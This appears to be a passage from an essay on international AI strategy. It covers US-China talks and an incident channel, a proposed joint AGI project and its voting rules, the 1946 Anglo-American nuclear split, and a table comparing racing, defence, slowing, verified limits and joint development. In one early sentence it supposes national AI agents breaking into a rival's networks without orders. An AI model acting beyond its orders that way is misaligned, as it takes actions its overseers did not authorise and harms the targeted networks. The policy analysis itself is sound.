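On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect the competition over AI, and the US Commerce Department had tightened chip controls three days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes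 linger* reported that the chip dispute remained open and that the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The two governments had therefore agreed on regular talks, a channel for incidents, and one principle for military operations. None of this limits what either side may build. The channel could still matter a great deal if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders, because officials could quickly explain what had happened. Their explanation would be more believable if the two sides had already exchanged information about smaller incidents.

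### Building it in one shared project

A joint project would remove the race between its members. They would put their best researchers and chips into one organisation, ban similar work elsewhere, and share the results. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose making such a body the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. With no competitors, it could spend as long as it needed on safety.

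A shared international project would require rivals to give up their own projects and trust the host country not to seize the shared one. The leader would have to give up control of its best model and teach its rivals most of what it knew. As with a single national project, no independent developer would have comparable AI to check the project's models.

The project would become a single holder of powerful AI, so its voting rules would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments control it, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving a harmful use. If a majority is enough, the use goes ahead about 6 per cent of the time. If all five have to agree, this falls to about 0.03 per cent. But requiring unanimity also blocks good decisions. If each government has an 80 per cent chance of approving a useful medical project, a majority approves it 94 per cent of the time, but all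 five approve it only 33 per cent of the time. The votes also wouldn't really be independent, since the five governments might agree to dominate everyone else.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how a partner can lose access. In the 1943 Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States combined their work and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. The factories were in the United States. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which then had to build its own bomb. Britain and the United States had been close wartime allies, and China would have much more reason to fear being cut off. It could ask for data centres in several countries and a system that needs every member's key to run the model, but a host country could still copy the weights if its engineers found a way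 round the system.

A less ambitious version would share inspections but leave separate developers to build the AI. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with broader legitimacy than any single coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. That would avoid having a single holder of the AI, but it wouldn't end the race to build it.

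A joint project would be in trouble if members kept their best researchers at home. They would have little reason to do this unless they doubted the project or were preparing to leave it.

### Comparing the options

The options can be combined to some extent. A leader could help defenders repair their software while negotiating a limit, and would lose little if the talks failed. A joint project is much harder to combine with an attempt to gain military superiority over its other members.

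The case for going first is strongest when the rival will race whatever the leader does. A moratorium or a joint project would then fail, and slowing down would be safe only while the lead lasted. The case is much weaker if the rival would hold back, because going first could start the race its supporters fear. In the table, a short lead is about four months, as in the running example, and a long lead is two years or more.

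| Option | Short lead | Long lead | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going first | Probably too little for lasting security, unless AI research speeds up greatly | Could bring a large military advantage, with a higher risk of attack or a power grab | May start an unnecessary race | Helps the leader to stay ahead, but leaves less time for safety |
| Defence first | Helps well-staffed defenders most, while volunteers fall behind | Gives time to repair more software and prepare medical defences | Still protects against criminals and terrorists | Still useful, but doesn't stop the rival's programme |
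| Coordinated slowing | Gains a few months at most unless the rival joins | Could gain the year or two that Amodei wants | Both sides gain time for safety research | The leader has to speed up again before its lead runs out |
| Verified limit | A cheat could overtake the leader within months, so inspections must be fast | Easier for the leader to accept, but the rival may want a share of the benefits | Can last if inspectors find violations early | Fails, and the leader loses whatever time it takes to notice |
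| Joint project | Members contribute similar amounts, so equal control is easier to accept | The leader gives up the most and has least reason to join | Removes the race but creates a single holder | Can't include the rival, so the race continues |
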